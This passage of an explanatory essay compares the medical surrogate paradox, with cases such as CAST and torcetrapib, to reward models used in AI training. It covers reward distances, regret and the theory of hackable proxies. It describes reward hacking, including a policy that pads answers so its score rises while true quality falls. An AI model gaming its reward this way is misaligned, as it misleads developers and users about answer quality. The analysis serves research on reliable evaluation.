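The paradox arises most simply when a treatment also harms patients directly. Suppose a drug raises the surrogate by 1 unit, which adds 0.5 points to a patient's health score, but the drug also has another effect that lowers the score by 1 point. Each patient's score falls by half a point, while anyone who sees only the surrogate expects it to rise by half a point. As with the cholesterol drug that had a side effect, comparing patients on the drug with one another doesn't reveal the harm. If doubling the dose doubles both effects, the higher dose looks better on the surrogate but lowers the health score by a full point.

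Confounding can produce the paradox even when the drug affects health only through the surrogate. In the next example, each unit of the surrogate lowers health by half a point, but physically fit people have more of it and are healthier for other reasons.

| Patient | Surrogate | Health score |
|---|---|---|
| Fit, untreated | 3 | 2.5 |
| Unfit, untreated | 1 | −0.5 |
| Fit, on the drug | 4 | 2.0 |
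| Unfit, on the drug | 2 | −1.0 |

Among untreated patients, each extra unit of the surrogate goes with 1.5 extra points of health, and the same is true among patients on the drug. But the drug raises the surrogate by 1 unit and lowers every patient's health by half a point. A researcher who assumed that the association was causal would have expected the drug to add 1.5 points.

The remaining route is non-transitivity, which means that the drug changes the surrogate in one group of people while the surrogate matters in another.

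| Patients | Drug's effect on the surrogate | Effect of one unit of surrogate on health | Drug's effect on health |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Average | +0.8 | +0.4 | −0.4 |

The drug raises the surrogate by 0.8 on average, and raising everyone's surrogate by one unit would add 0.4 points of health on average. Multiplying these averages gives a predicted gain of 0.32 points, but the drug causes a loss of 0.4, even though it has no side effects. Chen and colleagues constructed a similar case, which *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) reprints. In their case, the treatment's average effect is 0.622 on the surrogate but −0.049 on the outcome, even though the surrogate's average effect on the outcome is 0.301.

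Ju and Geng (2010), in *Criteria for surrogate end points based on causal distributions*, attribute cases like this to unobserved confounders. In the table, the confounder is whatever determines a patient's group, because it affects both how the surrogate responds and how much the surrogate matters. Confounding and non-transitivity therefore overlap, and not every real failure will fit neatly under one label.

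*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule out the paradox. Patients with higher surrogate values must tend to have better outcomes in both arms of the trial. The treatment must shift the whole distribution of the surrogate upward, not just its average. And among patients with the same surrogate value, those on the treatment must do at least as well as those on placebo.

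To see why this is enough, write $\mu_1(s)$ and $\mu_0(s)$ for the average outcome of treated and untreated patients whose surrogate is $s$. As before, $S_1$ and $S_0$ are the surrogate with and without treatment, and $T_1$ and $T_0$ are the outcomes. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[T_1] = \mathbb{E}[\mu_1(S_1)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[\mu_0(S_1)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[\mu_0(S_0)] = \mathbb{E}[T_0].$$

The first inequality holds because treated patients do at least as well as untreated patients with the same surrogate value. The second holds because the treatment shifts the surrogate upward and $\mu_0$ rises with the surrogate. The first inequality fails in the direct harm example, where treated patients do 1 point worse than untreated patients with the same surrogate value, and in the confounding example, where they do 2 points worse.

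A treatment can violate these conditions and still help patients, so a violation is hard to interpret. *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (Hsiao and Parast, 2026) raises a more basic objection. Researchers can check the conditions only in a study that measured the true outcome, and such a study already shows whether the treatment did harm. They want to know whether the paradox will occur in the next study, which measures only the surrogate.

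VanderWeele suggested asking about the three routes directly in that situation. As MacCormick and colleagues present it, researchers use what they know of the biology to judge whether a harmful direct effect, a confounded association or a mismatch between patients is plausible. If all three seem unlikely, they can trust the surrogate more. This advice is sensible, but it depends on somebody thinking of the harm in advance.

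### The arrhythmia drugs

Survivors of a heart attack often have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. Those who have many are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppress these beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saves lives. *Preliminary report* (1989), the first publication of its results, notes that nobody knew whether treating the extra beats reduced the risk of sudden death.

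Patients had at least six extra beats an hour and few or no symptoms. Before randomization, each tried one or more of the drugs, and only those who responded could continue, which favored the surrogate. 2 Minute Medicine, a site that summarizes medical research, puts the required suppression at 80–90%. The researchers then randomly assigned these patients to keep taking a drug that had suppressed their extra beats or to switch to a placebo.

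The trial ended early for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. According to NEJM Journal Watch, after an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Not related to the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

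The drugs raised the death rate from 3.5% to 8.3%, and most of the additional deaths were from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (Pratt and Moye) reports a 3.6-fold increase in arrhythmic deaths at the interim analysis. In the final count, the increase was about 2.6-fold. Such a drop is normal because trials tend to stop when interim results happen to be extreme.

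These patients' moderate risk limited the number of deaths a drug could prevent, which made it easier for a drug to do net harm. About 22 in every 1,000 placebo patients died of arrhythmia, so a drug that prevented all of these deaths would have saved 22 lives per 1,000. Encainide and flecainide caused about 35 extra arrhythmic deaths per 1,000. Pratt and Moye, however, found the result especially surprising because the patients were at only moderate risk.

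The usual explanation is that the drugs caused the deaths directly. Both slow the spread of electrical signals through the heart, which suppresses extra beats under ordinary conditions but can start a fatal rhythm when part of the heart is short of blood. The deaths from other heart problems fit this explanation loosely, since 11 patients on the drugs and 3 on placebo died of shock after another heart attack. The researchers wrote in 1991 that the mechanism was unknown. Fainting, heart failure and nonfatal heart attacks were about equally common in the two groups, so these less serious events did not reveal the harm.

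Non-transitivity is a less likely explanation because CAST included only patients who had responded to a drug. At least at the start, then, the average improvement in the surrogate couldn't hide a group whose extra beats had become more frequent.

Confounding probably contributed to the doctors' faith in the drugs. Goldstein and colleagues (1995) found that CAST patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress were more likely to survive. A doctor who saw patients who responded well to the drugs survive would naturally credit the suppression, but a good response may have been mostly a sign of a healthier heart.

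The trial continued with a third drug, moricizine. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) explains that the researchers changed the entry rules to find patients at higher risk, who had more to gain. Patients now had to have weaker hearts and enroll within 90 days of a heart attack. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 without it. The researchers stopped that trial as well.

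By then the drugs had been in use for years. Hsiao and Parast cite an estimate that the mistake killed thousands of people. The drugs more than doubled the death rate, so CAST could detect the harm with only 1,498 patients in ten months. Detecting a 10% increase would have required a trial many times that size.

### HDL, bone density and cancer progression

Torcetrapib raises HDL, which doctors used to call "good cholesterol" because people who have more of it have fewer heart attacks. Barter and colleagues (2007) reported a trial in 15,067 patients at high cardiovascular risk, all of whom took a statin. Half also took torcetrapib. After a year, their HDL had risen by 72% and their LDL, the harmful kind, had fallen by 25%. But 93 patients on torcetrapib died, compared with 59 on the statin alone, and the torcetrapib group had 25% more major cardiovascular events.

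Direct harm can explain why patients on torcetrapib died. The drug raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 mm Hg and increased aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. Confounding seems to explain why the expected benefit never came, because later evidence suggests that raising HDL does little for the heart. Evacetrapib, a related drug without the same effect on blood pressure, more than doubled HDL in a trial of about 12,000 patients, but cardiovascular events were as common as on placebo. It also lowered LDL by about 30%, so even that better-established surrogate gave the wrong prediction. Voight and colleagues (2012) also found that people born with a gene variant that raises HDL have no fewer heart attacks than other people.

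Fluoride for osteoporosis had an equally plausible rationale. People with denser bones have fewer fractures, and fluoride stimulates the cells that build bone. Riggs and colleagues (1990) randomly assigned 202 women with previous spinal fractures to take either fluoride or a placebo for four years, and gave both groups calcium. Fluoride increased bone density by 35% in the spine and 12% at the neck of the thigh bone. The women on fluoride had 163 new spinal fractures and those on placebo had 136, a difference that could be chance. Outside the spine, the women on fluoride had 72 fractures and those on placebo had 24.

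In untreated people, denser bone usually just has more of the same material. Fluoride enters the mineral and makes bone denser but more brittle, and a density scan can't detect the brittleness. Density also rose in the spine while falling by 4% in the shaft of the forearm, which is something like non-transitivity within one body instead of across patients.

Bone density can still be a useful surrogate. In trials of later osteoporosis drugs, which mostly work by slowing the loss of normal bone, larger gains in density have gone with larger reductions in fractures. The surrogate and the patients were much the same as in the fluoride trial, and the difference was how the treatment raised bone density.

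Cancer drugs more often fail to prolong life than shorten it, but venetoclax appeared to shorten it in patients with multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. Doctors trusted progression-free survival, the time until the disease progresses or the patient dies, because most patients eventually relapse and die of myeloma, so delaying relapse ought to delay death. In a trial that Kumar and colleagues reported in 2020, 194 patients received venetoclax and 97 received a placebo, on top of standard treatment. Median progression-free survival was 22.4 months with venetoclax and 11.5 months with placebo. At the time of the analysis, 21% of the venetoclax patients had died, compared with 11% of the placebo patients.

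Eight patients on venetoclax died of infections during treatment and none did on placebo, which suggests direct harm. The surrogate counts both relapses and deaths, but it still improved because relapses were so much more common that preventing them outweighed the extra deaths. Non-transitivity may also have played a part, since patients whose cancer had a particular chromosome change benefited most and showed no clear excess of deaths. This case is weaker than CAST because the trial was small and the gap in deaths narrowed with longer follow-up.

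Kemp and Prasad describe how a cancer surrogate can also mislead when patients drop out of a trial. Everolimus extended progression-free survival in breast cancer by 6.5 months in one trial without improving survival. The drug is toxic, and patients who leave a trial because of side effects no longer count toward the measurement of progression. If the sickest patients tend to leave, those who remain look healthier than the whole group. Kemp and Prasad report that the entire 6.5-month gain can disappear under different assumptions about the patients who left, so the drug may have delayed progression much less than the trial suggested.

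### How common is the paradox?

We can't tell from a list of failures how often they occur. The closest Kemp and Prasad come to a count is a group of 36 cancer drugs that reached the US market between 2004 and 2008 based on a surrogate. After a median of 4.4 years, later trials had shown that five of them prolonged survival and had failed to show this for 18. The effect of the other 13 on survival was still unknown.

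This is a poor record, but it counts drugs that failed to prolong survival, not drugs that shortened it. Bevacizumab for breast cancer is typical of the 18. It delayed progression by 5.9 months and won approval in 2008, but follow-up trials found more toxicity with no gain in survival or quality of life, and the US authorities withdrew the approval in 2011. Patients who suffer side effects for no benefit are worse off, so a useless drug can also be a harmful one. Of the 18 drugs, one improved patients' quality of life and two made it worse.

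A sign reversal in the main outcome seems to be much rarer than a lack of benefit. The Netflix experiments, which tested very similar treatments, included no significant reversal. But the rate in medicine is hard to know, because a reversal is found only if someone runs a large trial of a drug that doctors already believe in.

Blood pressure is probably the best example of a reliable surrogate. Ettehad and colleagues (2016) combined 123 trials with more than 600,000 participants and found that each 10 mm Hg reduction in systolic pressure lowered the rate of major cardiovascular events by 20% and the death rate by 13%. The trials covered several drug classes that lower blood pressure by different mechanisms. Confounding and direct harm are therefore less of a worry, because the drugs share an effect on blood pressure but not their side effects.

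If a 10 mm Hg drop in blood pressure means 20% fewer events, torcetrapib's 5.4 mm Hg rise should mean roughly 13% more. The trial found 25% more, even though LDL fell. So blood pressure can account for perhaps half of the harm, and something else about the drug must have caused the rest. A team that monitored blood pressure as a second surrogate would have seen a warning but still underestimated the danger.

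In HIV, the amount of virus in the blood has been a dependable surrogate for illness and death. ACTG 320, one of the trials that established modern treatment, compared a three-drug combination with two drugs in 1,156 patients. The three drugs suppressed the virus far more effectively, and 6% of the patients who took them developed AIDS or died, compared with 11% of those on two drugs. The surrogate is very close to the cause of the disease, so its association with illness and death is less likely to come from another factor.

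Other successes are specific to one disease or drug. Kemp and Prasad cite disease-free survival after colon cancer surgery, which had a trial-level $R^2$ of 0.9 in 15 trials. Hsiao and Parast mention imatinib, a leukemia drug that reached patients early because it normalized blood counts and reduced the number of abnormal cells. Longer studies confirmed that it prolonged survival.

A drug can improve a surrogate but help the patient mainly through some other effect. Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025), in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, give the example of Jardiance, which won approval for type 2 diabetes because it lowers blood sugar. Two years later, a trial showed that it also reduces cardiovascular deaths. But drugs of this class also protect the hearts of people who don't have diabetes, so lower blood sugar is unlikely to be the main reason. Jardiance's success is therefore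 little reason to expect the next drug that lowers blood sugar to prevent deaths.

### Estimating the risk in a new study

VanderWeele concluded that the best protection against the paradox is evidence from many trials. In 2015, Michael Elliott and colleagues used such evidence to estimate the probability of the paradox in a new trial. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes the method, which fits a two-dimensional normal distribution to the treatment effects on the surrogate and the outcome in past trials, then calculates how likely a new trial is to show benefit on the surrogate and harm on the outcome.

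This risk depends on the size of the effects as well as on how closely they correlate. Measure both effects in units of their standard deviation across trials, let $m$ be their average (the same for both, for simplicity), and let $\rho$ be their correlation. For a new treatment whose effect on the surrogate is $\alpha$, the effect on the outcome is below zero with probability

$$P(\beta < 0 \mid \alpha) = \Phi\!\left(-\,\frac{m + \rho\,(\alpha - m)}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}\right),$$

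where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take a new treatment that falls half a standard deviation short of the average effect on the surrogate. If past effects averaged 1 and the correlation is 0.9, the risk of harm is 10%. If they averaged 3 and the correlation is only 0.3, the risk is 0.1%.

By the German standard, a surrogate with a correlation of 0.9 could qualify as valid, while one with a correlation of 0.3 never could. Yet the risk of harm is much lower in the second case. This is because nearly all earlier treatments helped and the new one is assumed to belong to the same population; the surrogate contributes almost nothing. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues add patient characteristics to the calculation, since a new trial may enroll more of the people for whom the surrogate is misleading.

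Hsiao, Tian and Parast consider a harder case, with only one earlier study. Study A measured both the surrogate and the outcome, and Study B measured only the surrogate. If the curves $\mu_1(s)$ and $\mu_0(s)$ from Study A also held in Study B, researchers could predict the treatment's effect there simply by reading each patient's expected outcome off the curve for that patient's arm and subtracting the control group's average from the treated group's.

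Since the curves could easily differ in a new study, the method varies them at random:

1. Estimate the two curves from Study A.
2. Draw a new pair of curves that deviate from them. In the main version the deviations follow a Gaussian process, a standard way to generate random smooth curves. Its variance $\sigma^2$ sets how far the new curves stray, and its length scale $\theta$ sets how gradually the deviation changes from one surrogate value to the next.
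3. Use the new curves and the surrogate values from Study B to calculate the treatment's effect on the outcome.
4. Repeat this, for example 500 times.

The resilience probability is the share of draws in which the effect is negative, so a low value is good, despite the name. The resilience bound is a low percentile of the effects. If it is the tenth percentile, a bound above zero means at least 90% of the draws show a benefit. The resilience set contains all combinations of $\sigma^2$ and $\theta$ for which the bound is at or above zero.

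Hsiao and colleagues used 830 patients from ACTG 320 as Study A and 352 from another HIV trial as Study B. The surrogate was the change in the number of CD4 immune cells over 24 weeks, and the outcome was the amount of virus in the blood. With $\sigma^2 = 1.25$ and $\theta = 2$, the resilience probability was 0.014 and the tenth percentile was 0.41, which suggests a low risk of the paradox. But the amount of virus in the blood is itself a surrogate, so the 0.014 is not an estimate of the risk that the treatment makes patients sicker.

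The result also depends heavily on $\sigma^2$, which the researchers chose. Under the Gaussian process, the calculated effects follow a normal distribution, and the two reported numbers imply a mean of about 0.98 and a standard deviation of about 0.45. Quadrupling $\sigma^2$ doubles that standard deviation, which raises the resilience probability from 1.4% to about 14% and moves the bound below zero. A larger $\theta$ has a similar effect, because a deviation that changes gradually moves all patients in the same direction, while rapid ups and downs mostly average out.

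Hsiao and colleagues acknowledge that the right values can't be determined from a single earlier study. This makes the resilience set the most useful of the three measures, because it leaves the choice of values open and shows how different Study B would have to be for the conclusion to change.

The method also centers the random curves on those from Study A, which assumes, before any outcomes in Study B are known, that a change for the worse is no more likely than a change for the better. This assumption seems more doubtful than the choice of parameters. It is reasonable if Study B tests the same treatment in somewhat different patients, as the HIV example roughly did, but much less reasonable for a new drug. An earlier statin trial could have supplied the curves for a torcetrapib trial, but neither those curves nor the HDL measurements would have reflected torcetrapib's effect on blood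 pressure. The method would have given a low probability of harm unless someone had deliberately allowed for very large deviations.

With several earlier studies, researchers can estimate how much the curves vary instead of assuming it. Hsiao and Parast do this in their later paper. In simulations with ten earlier studies, their flexible version estimated the probability of the paradox at 76% on average when the true probability was 77%, and at 8% when it was 8%. But the estimate depends heavily on the shape assumed for the curves. When they assumed straight lines in the second case, the estimate was 84%.

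Hsiao and Parast tested their method on data from a schizophrenia trial, treating each of 28 psychiatrists as a separate study. The surrogate was an 18-item symptom scale, and the outcome was a 30-item scale that covers much of the same ground. They held out one psychiatrist whose patients showed the paradox and one whose patients didn't, and estimated the risk for each from the other 26. The estimates were 15% and 2%, in the right order, which they take as support for the method. But the standard errors were 35 and 31 percentage points, so the estimates are too imprecise to reliably distinguish the two. Some psychiatrists had as few as six patients per arm, so the one apparent case of the paradox may also have been chance.

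## What are the treatment, the surrogate and the outcome when a reward model is tested?

The treatment, the surrogate and the outcome were clear in the schizophrenia trial, but for reward models there are two reasonable ways to assign these roles, and they lead to different conclusions.

When a developer has twenty candidate reward models but lacks the budget to train a policy on each, the treatment is the choice of reward model, the surrogate is that model's distance from the true reward, and the outcome is the regret of the trained policy. When a developer has already changed a policy and wants to know whether its answers have improved without paying people to read them, the treatment is the change of policy, the surrogate is a reward model's score for each answer, and the outcome is the answer's true reward.

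| | Testing a distance | Testing a score |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | Training on one reward model instead of another | Switching from one policy to another |
| Surrogate | The reward model's distance from the true reward | The reward model's score for an answer |
| True endpoint | Regret after training | The answer's true reward |
| Patient | One training run | One answer |
| Trial | One setting: an environment, a starting policy, an optimizer and an optimization strength | One comparison of two policies on the same questions |
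| What a valid surrogate saves | Training | Human judgment |

The reward model is the treatment in the first translation and the measuring instrument in the second, so evidence for one doesn't automatically support the other. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) presents a version of the second translation, with a language model judge in place of the reward model. The first translation extrapolates from the medical criteria, so its consequences are inferences unless a named source supports them.

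### Equal distance, unequal regret

For a distance, Prentice's main criterion becomes

$$P(\text{regret} \mid \text{distance, reward model}) = P(\text{regret} \mid \text{distance}).$$

Within one setting, two reward models at the same distance from the true reward can lead to different regret, even without chance differences between training runs. For example, suppose a question has four possible answers, and the starting policy gives each equally often.

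| Answer | True reward | Model that swaps the best two | Model that swaps the worst two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Both models' scores have a correlation of 0.8 with the true reward, which gives an EPIC distance of 0.32. Both models rank five of the six pairs correctly, for a ranking accuracy of 83%. They are also equally far from the true reward under a STARC metric that uses the L2 norm throughout. But a policy fully optimized on the first model always gives answer B and has a regret of 1, while a policy fully optimized on the second always gives answer A and has a regret of 0.

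Prentice's underlying definition fails here because the distance and the regret can each change without the other. Switching between the two models changes only the regret. Replacing the true reward with the model that swaps the worst two raises the distance from 0 to 0.32 but leaves the regret the same.

The result also depends on optimization strength. The next table gives the regret of best-of-n selection, compared with best-of-n selection on the true reward.

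| n | Best two swapped | Worst two swapped |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| 16 | 0.98 | Below 0.001 |
| No limit | 1 | 0 |

At n = 2 the criterion holds for these two models, because selection then compares only two answers, and each model gets one such comparison wrong by one point. With more answers to choose from, only mistakes near the top matter. EPIC, DARD and STARC don't take optimization strength as an input, so each model's distance is the same in every row of the table.

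Even a distance of zero doesn't determine the regret when training stops short of the optimum. Multiplying every score by ten leaves the distance at zero, but if the developer keeps the same penalty for drift, it has the same effect as cutting that penalty to a tenth, and the policy moves further from where it began. Whether this happens depends on the optimizer. As *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) explains, the training method GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same question. Standard GRPO then divides the difference by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the factor of ten, but the variant Dr. GRPO does not. Two developers with the same reward model and starting policy therefore run different trials if one uses GRPO and the other uses Dr. GRPO.

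We shouldn't expect the criterion to hold exactly, so in practice it matters how much regret varies at a given distance. Skalse and colleagues measured correlations between distance and regret of 0.78 for EPIC and 0.87 for one of the better STARC metrics. Based on the squares of these correlations, a linear prediction from distance would leave about 39% of the variation in regret unexplained for EPIC and 24% for the STARC metric.

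A distance also has no individual-level association with the outcome, because all training runs on the same reward model share one distance, while each patient in a drug trial has their own cholesterol level. The evidence has to come from comparisons between reward models, so a medical method for trials of many different treatments is useful. *Bivariate network meta-analysis for surrogate endpoint evaluation* separates the relation across trials that compare the same two treatments from the relation across different treatments, and notes that the first may differ between pairs of treatments.

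A developer choosing among new reward models for a familiar training setup needs to know how distance relates to regret across treatments. If the developer keeps the same candidates but plans to train harder, the relation across trials matters instead, and the distances can't show it because they stay the same while regret changes.

### Ranking accuracy describes answers

When the treatment is a change of policy, ranking accuracy is an individual-level association. It measures how scores and true rewards vary together across answers, so by definition it can't establish how a change in the average score relates to a change in the average true reward. The two changes can even go in opposite directions. Suppose training teaches a policy to pad its answers, and padding makes each answer half a point worse for the reader but raises its reward model score by 1.5 points.

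| | Starting policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| True rewards of four answers | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 |
| Scores of the same answers | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5, 3.5, 4.5, 5.5 |
| Ranking accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Average score | 2.5 | 4 |
| Average true reward | 2.5 | 2 |

The reward model ranks the answers within each policy perfectly but rates the worse policy higher. Comparing each padded answer with each original one would reveal this error, since the reward model ranks only 9 of those 16 pairs correctly. But the padded answers don't exist until the developer has trained the policy that produces them.

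Breast cancer offers a real case of the same gap. Some patients receive drugs before surgery. If a pathologist then finds no invasive cancer left in the removed tissue, doctors call this a pathological complete response. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) discusses a meta-analysis of 12 trials with 11,955 patients. Patients with a complete response had relapses and other such events at 44% of the rate of other patients. Yet the trial-level $R^2$ was only 0.03, so a treatment's effect on the response rate was almost useless for predicting its effect on these events. Some researchers argued that the patient-level association alone justified accepting complete response as a surrogate, but Buyse and colleagues call that argument unfounded.

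Besides direct effects and confounding, they say such gaps can arise because doctors may treat patients more aggressively after surgery if the tumor has not disappeared. This can even out survival between a treatment with a high response rate and one with a low rate. Similarly, an AI team that sees a poor score for a reward model may collect more data, strengthen the penalty for drift or stop training early. In the team's past runs, the score would then look less predictive than if nobody had acted on it.

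Landesberg and Narayan's version of Prentice's criterion for this translation requires that, once you know the question and the answer's score, knowing which policy wrote the answer doesn't help you predict its true reward. The padding example fails this criterion badly, because an answer that scores about 3.5 has a true reward of about 3.5 if the starting policy wrote it and 1.5 if the trained one did.

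They point out that a weaker condition is enough for comparing average rewards: the errors in predicting true reward from the score must average zero for each policy. They tested this with 4,961 prompts and five policies. The relation they had learned from one policy held for three others but failed for a deliberately unhelpful policy, whose answers were worse by 0.31 on average than predicted from their scores. The "true" labels came from GPT-5, so the test compared two models' judgments. None of the policies had been trained against the judge, which would have been a harder test.

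An average can also hide harm on particular questions. Biostatisticians call the equivalent for patients the individual surrogate paradox. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) cites work by Ma and colleagues that bounds the share of people for whom a favorable surrogate conceals harm.

*Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the surrogate idea to AI agents and nearly reverses Prentice's test. Prentice asks whether anything else helps predict the outcome once the surrogate is known, while this paper tests whether the surrogate helps once facts that are easier to obtain are known. The agents wrote tests for 158 software bugs, and language model judges scored how well each agent had worked. The outcome was whether the agent's test reliably distinguished the faulty code from the real fix,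 which neither the agents nor the judges could see.

The best judge gave successful attempts a higher score than unsuccessful ones in 73% of pairs. But adding its score to a prediction based on the attempt's cost and visible result raised that prediction's accuracy on such pairs by only five percentage points, and adding the scores of four smaller judges made no detectable difference. These are still individual-level results, so they don't show whether an agent trained to earn higher scores from the judge would write better tests.

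### Consistent surrogates and unhackable proxies

Reward learning has its own version of the consistent surrogate. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a pair of reward functions hackable if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders:

$$G_{\hat R}(\pi) < G_{\hat R}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad G_R(\pi) > G_R(\pi').$$

A proxy is any reward function that stands in for the true one. The pair is unhackable if no change of policy that raises the proxy's return can lower the true return. If a change of policy is the treatment, an unhackable proxy is a consistent surrogate for every treatment within the set of policies under consideration. This correspondence is an inference from the two definitions. The medical definition is easier to satisfy because it can concern a single drug.

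The stricter version is demanding, as the main theorem of Skalse, Howe and colleagues shows. Over all stochastic policies, meaning policies that may choose at random, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if the two rank all policies identically or one of them is trivial, giving every policy the same return. A trivial proxy is useless for training.

An example with three answers to one question shows why. The proxy ranks the answers correctly but overrates the fair one.

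| Policy | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|
| Always the bad answer | 0 | 0 |
| Always the fair answer | 5 | 9 |
| Always the excellent answer | 10 | 10 |
| Excellent 70% of the time, otherwise bad | 7 | 7 |

The fair answer is worth as much under the true reward as a policy that gives the excellent answer 50% of the time and the bad one otherwise. Under the proxy, it is worth as much as a policy that gives the excellent answer 90% of the time. A policy with a percentage in between, such as 70%, beats the fair answer on the true reward and loses to it on the proxy. Such disagreement is impossible only if the two percentages match for every answer, which makes the proxy a rescaled version of the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues use this argument for policies that can pick a whole strategy at random, and need more mathematics for policies that randomize each action separately.

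A reward model with perfect ranking accuracy can therefore still be hackable. A nontrivial reward model for chat answers is unhackable over all policies only if it equals the true reward times a positive factor that is the same for every question, plus a constant that can differ between questions. Suppose a reward model doubles the differences between cooking answers but scores tax answers correctly, and the two topics are equally common. A new policy whose cooking answers are 1 point better and whose tax answers are 1.5 points worse would get a higher average score, although its average true reward would be lower.

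Restricting the set of policies can help, but the theorem still holds if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or only nearly deterministic policies. It applies to any set that contains all small variations on some policy.

A proxy can, however, be unhackable over a finite set of plans. In an example from the same paper, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 point. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable over the eight possible cleaning plans, because it never ranks a worse plan above a better one. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. The first proxy also becomes hackable if plans can be random. It ranks cleaning the attic on a coin flip, which is worth half a point under both reward functions, above cleaning the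 kitchen, which is truly worth 1 point but earns nothing from the proxy.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues also proved that every finite set of policies allows some unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this slightly by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each state, must not all lie on one line. The visit counts of two policies always lie on one line, and in that case a nontrivial proxy is unhackable exactly when it ranks the two policies in the same order as the true reward. The theorem shows only that a suitable proxy exists, so a developer still has to check whether a particular reward model is such a proxy.

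Medical evidence also covers a limited set of treatments. Cholesterol, for example, is a valid surrogate when the treatment is a statin. The nearest equivalent for a developer would be choosing among a few finished policies, but ordinary training searches a far larger set. The theorem may not strictly apply to a language model, which has far fewer parameters than there are possible texts and so can't represent every distribution over them. But training can shift probability among a handful of answers in small steps, and this seems to be enough to cause the problem in practice.

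A hackable proxy doesn't have to cause harm, though. In the three-answer example, fully optimizing the proxy leads to the excellent answer. Skalse, Howe and colleagues describe their definition as "arguably too strict", partly because it counts excellent behavior that the proxy undervalues and that training is unlikely to find, such as a robot solving climate change while learning to wash dishes. They suggest ignoring reversals that reduce true reward by less than some small amount. Soundness is a similar relaxation, since it allows some loss but limits its size.

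Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, observe that a proxy can correlate with the true reward under a reference policy but lose that correlation when it is optimized. By their definition, as restated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximizes it has a lower true return than the reference policy. This is very close to the surrogate paradox as most biostatisticians define it. Hackability in this sense is much easier to rule out than hackability over all policies, because it concerns only two policies. The 2025 paper proves that its repaired reward functions are not hackable in this sense.

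### Where the analogy is weak

A distance doesn't causally affect behavior. A researcher can change a reward model's EPIC distance by choosing different answers for the comparison, and the policy trained on that reward model will be exactly the same. An answer's score doesn't cause its true reward either. Landesberg and Narayan treat the two as parallel measurements of the same answer. Criteria that divide a treatment's effect into direct and indirect parts therefore fit both translations poorly, and trial-level association is the remaining criterion.

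A distance is also a less convenient surrogate than a blood test. A laboratory can measure cholesterol without knowing who will have a heart attack, but calculating a reward model's distance from the true reward requires the true reward or a stand-in for it.

The most serious difference is that training selects for the surrogate's errors. Suppose 100 answers are equally good, and a reward model's scores for them have random errors with a standard deviation of 1 point. The average score is about right, just as random errors in cholesterol readings average out over many patients. But the highest of the 100 scores is typically about 2.5 points too high, and best-of-100 selection picks the answer with that score.

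If the answers differ in quality, the same tendency can lower true reward. According to *Privacy Without Regret* (2026), the answer that best-of-n selects scores at least as high as a random answer from the starting model with probability n/(n + 1), or 99% at n = 99. The regret that selection can cause grows roughly in proportion to the reward model's typical error times $\sqrt{n}$.

A drug doesn't adapt to the blood test in this way. Medicine has a milder version of this problem, because companies screen many compounds and develop the ones that improve the surrogate most. But a company selects only a few compounds and tests them on patients, while policy gradient training adjusts the policy to the reward model's scores thousands of times before anyone checks the result. Surrogates that worked for drugs are therefore weak evidence that reward model scores will still predict the outcome after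 training.

The last difference is an advantage for AI developers, who can repeat training runs and give the same question to both policies. No patient can take both the drug and the placebo, which is why even a trial of a million people couldn't distinguish drug B from drug C. Developers can see the score and the true reward of both policies' answers to each question, so they can check whether true reward changed on questions where the score did not. Researchers can also build reward models with errors they choose and train on all of them, but no ethics board would approve a drug designed to improve cholesterol and cause heart attacks.

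Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in the STARC experiments, far more treatment comparisons than have been used to test any medical surrogate. But their environments were tiny. Computing power limits how often anyone can repeat a full-sized run, so most of the evidence will come from settings much smaller than those where developers want to use it.

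## How well has reward distance predicted trained policies in simulated tasks?

Gleave and colleagues ran the earliest test in the 2020 paper that introduced EPIC. They used a simulated task called PointMaze, where a small mass has to get around a wall to reach a goal. From the results, they concluded that a low distance from the true reward predicts successful policy training.

### Six reward functions in a maze

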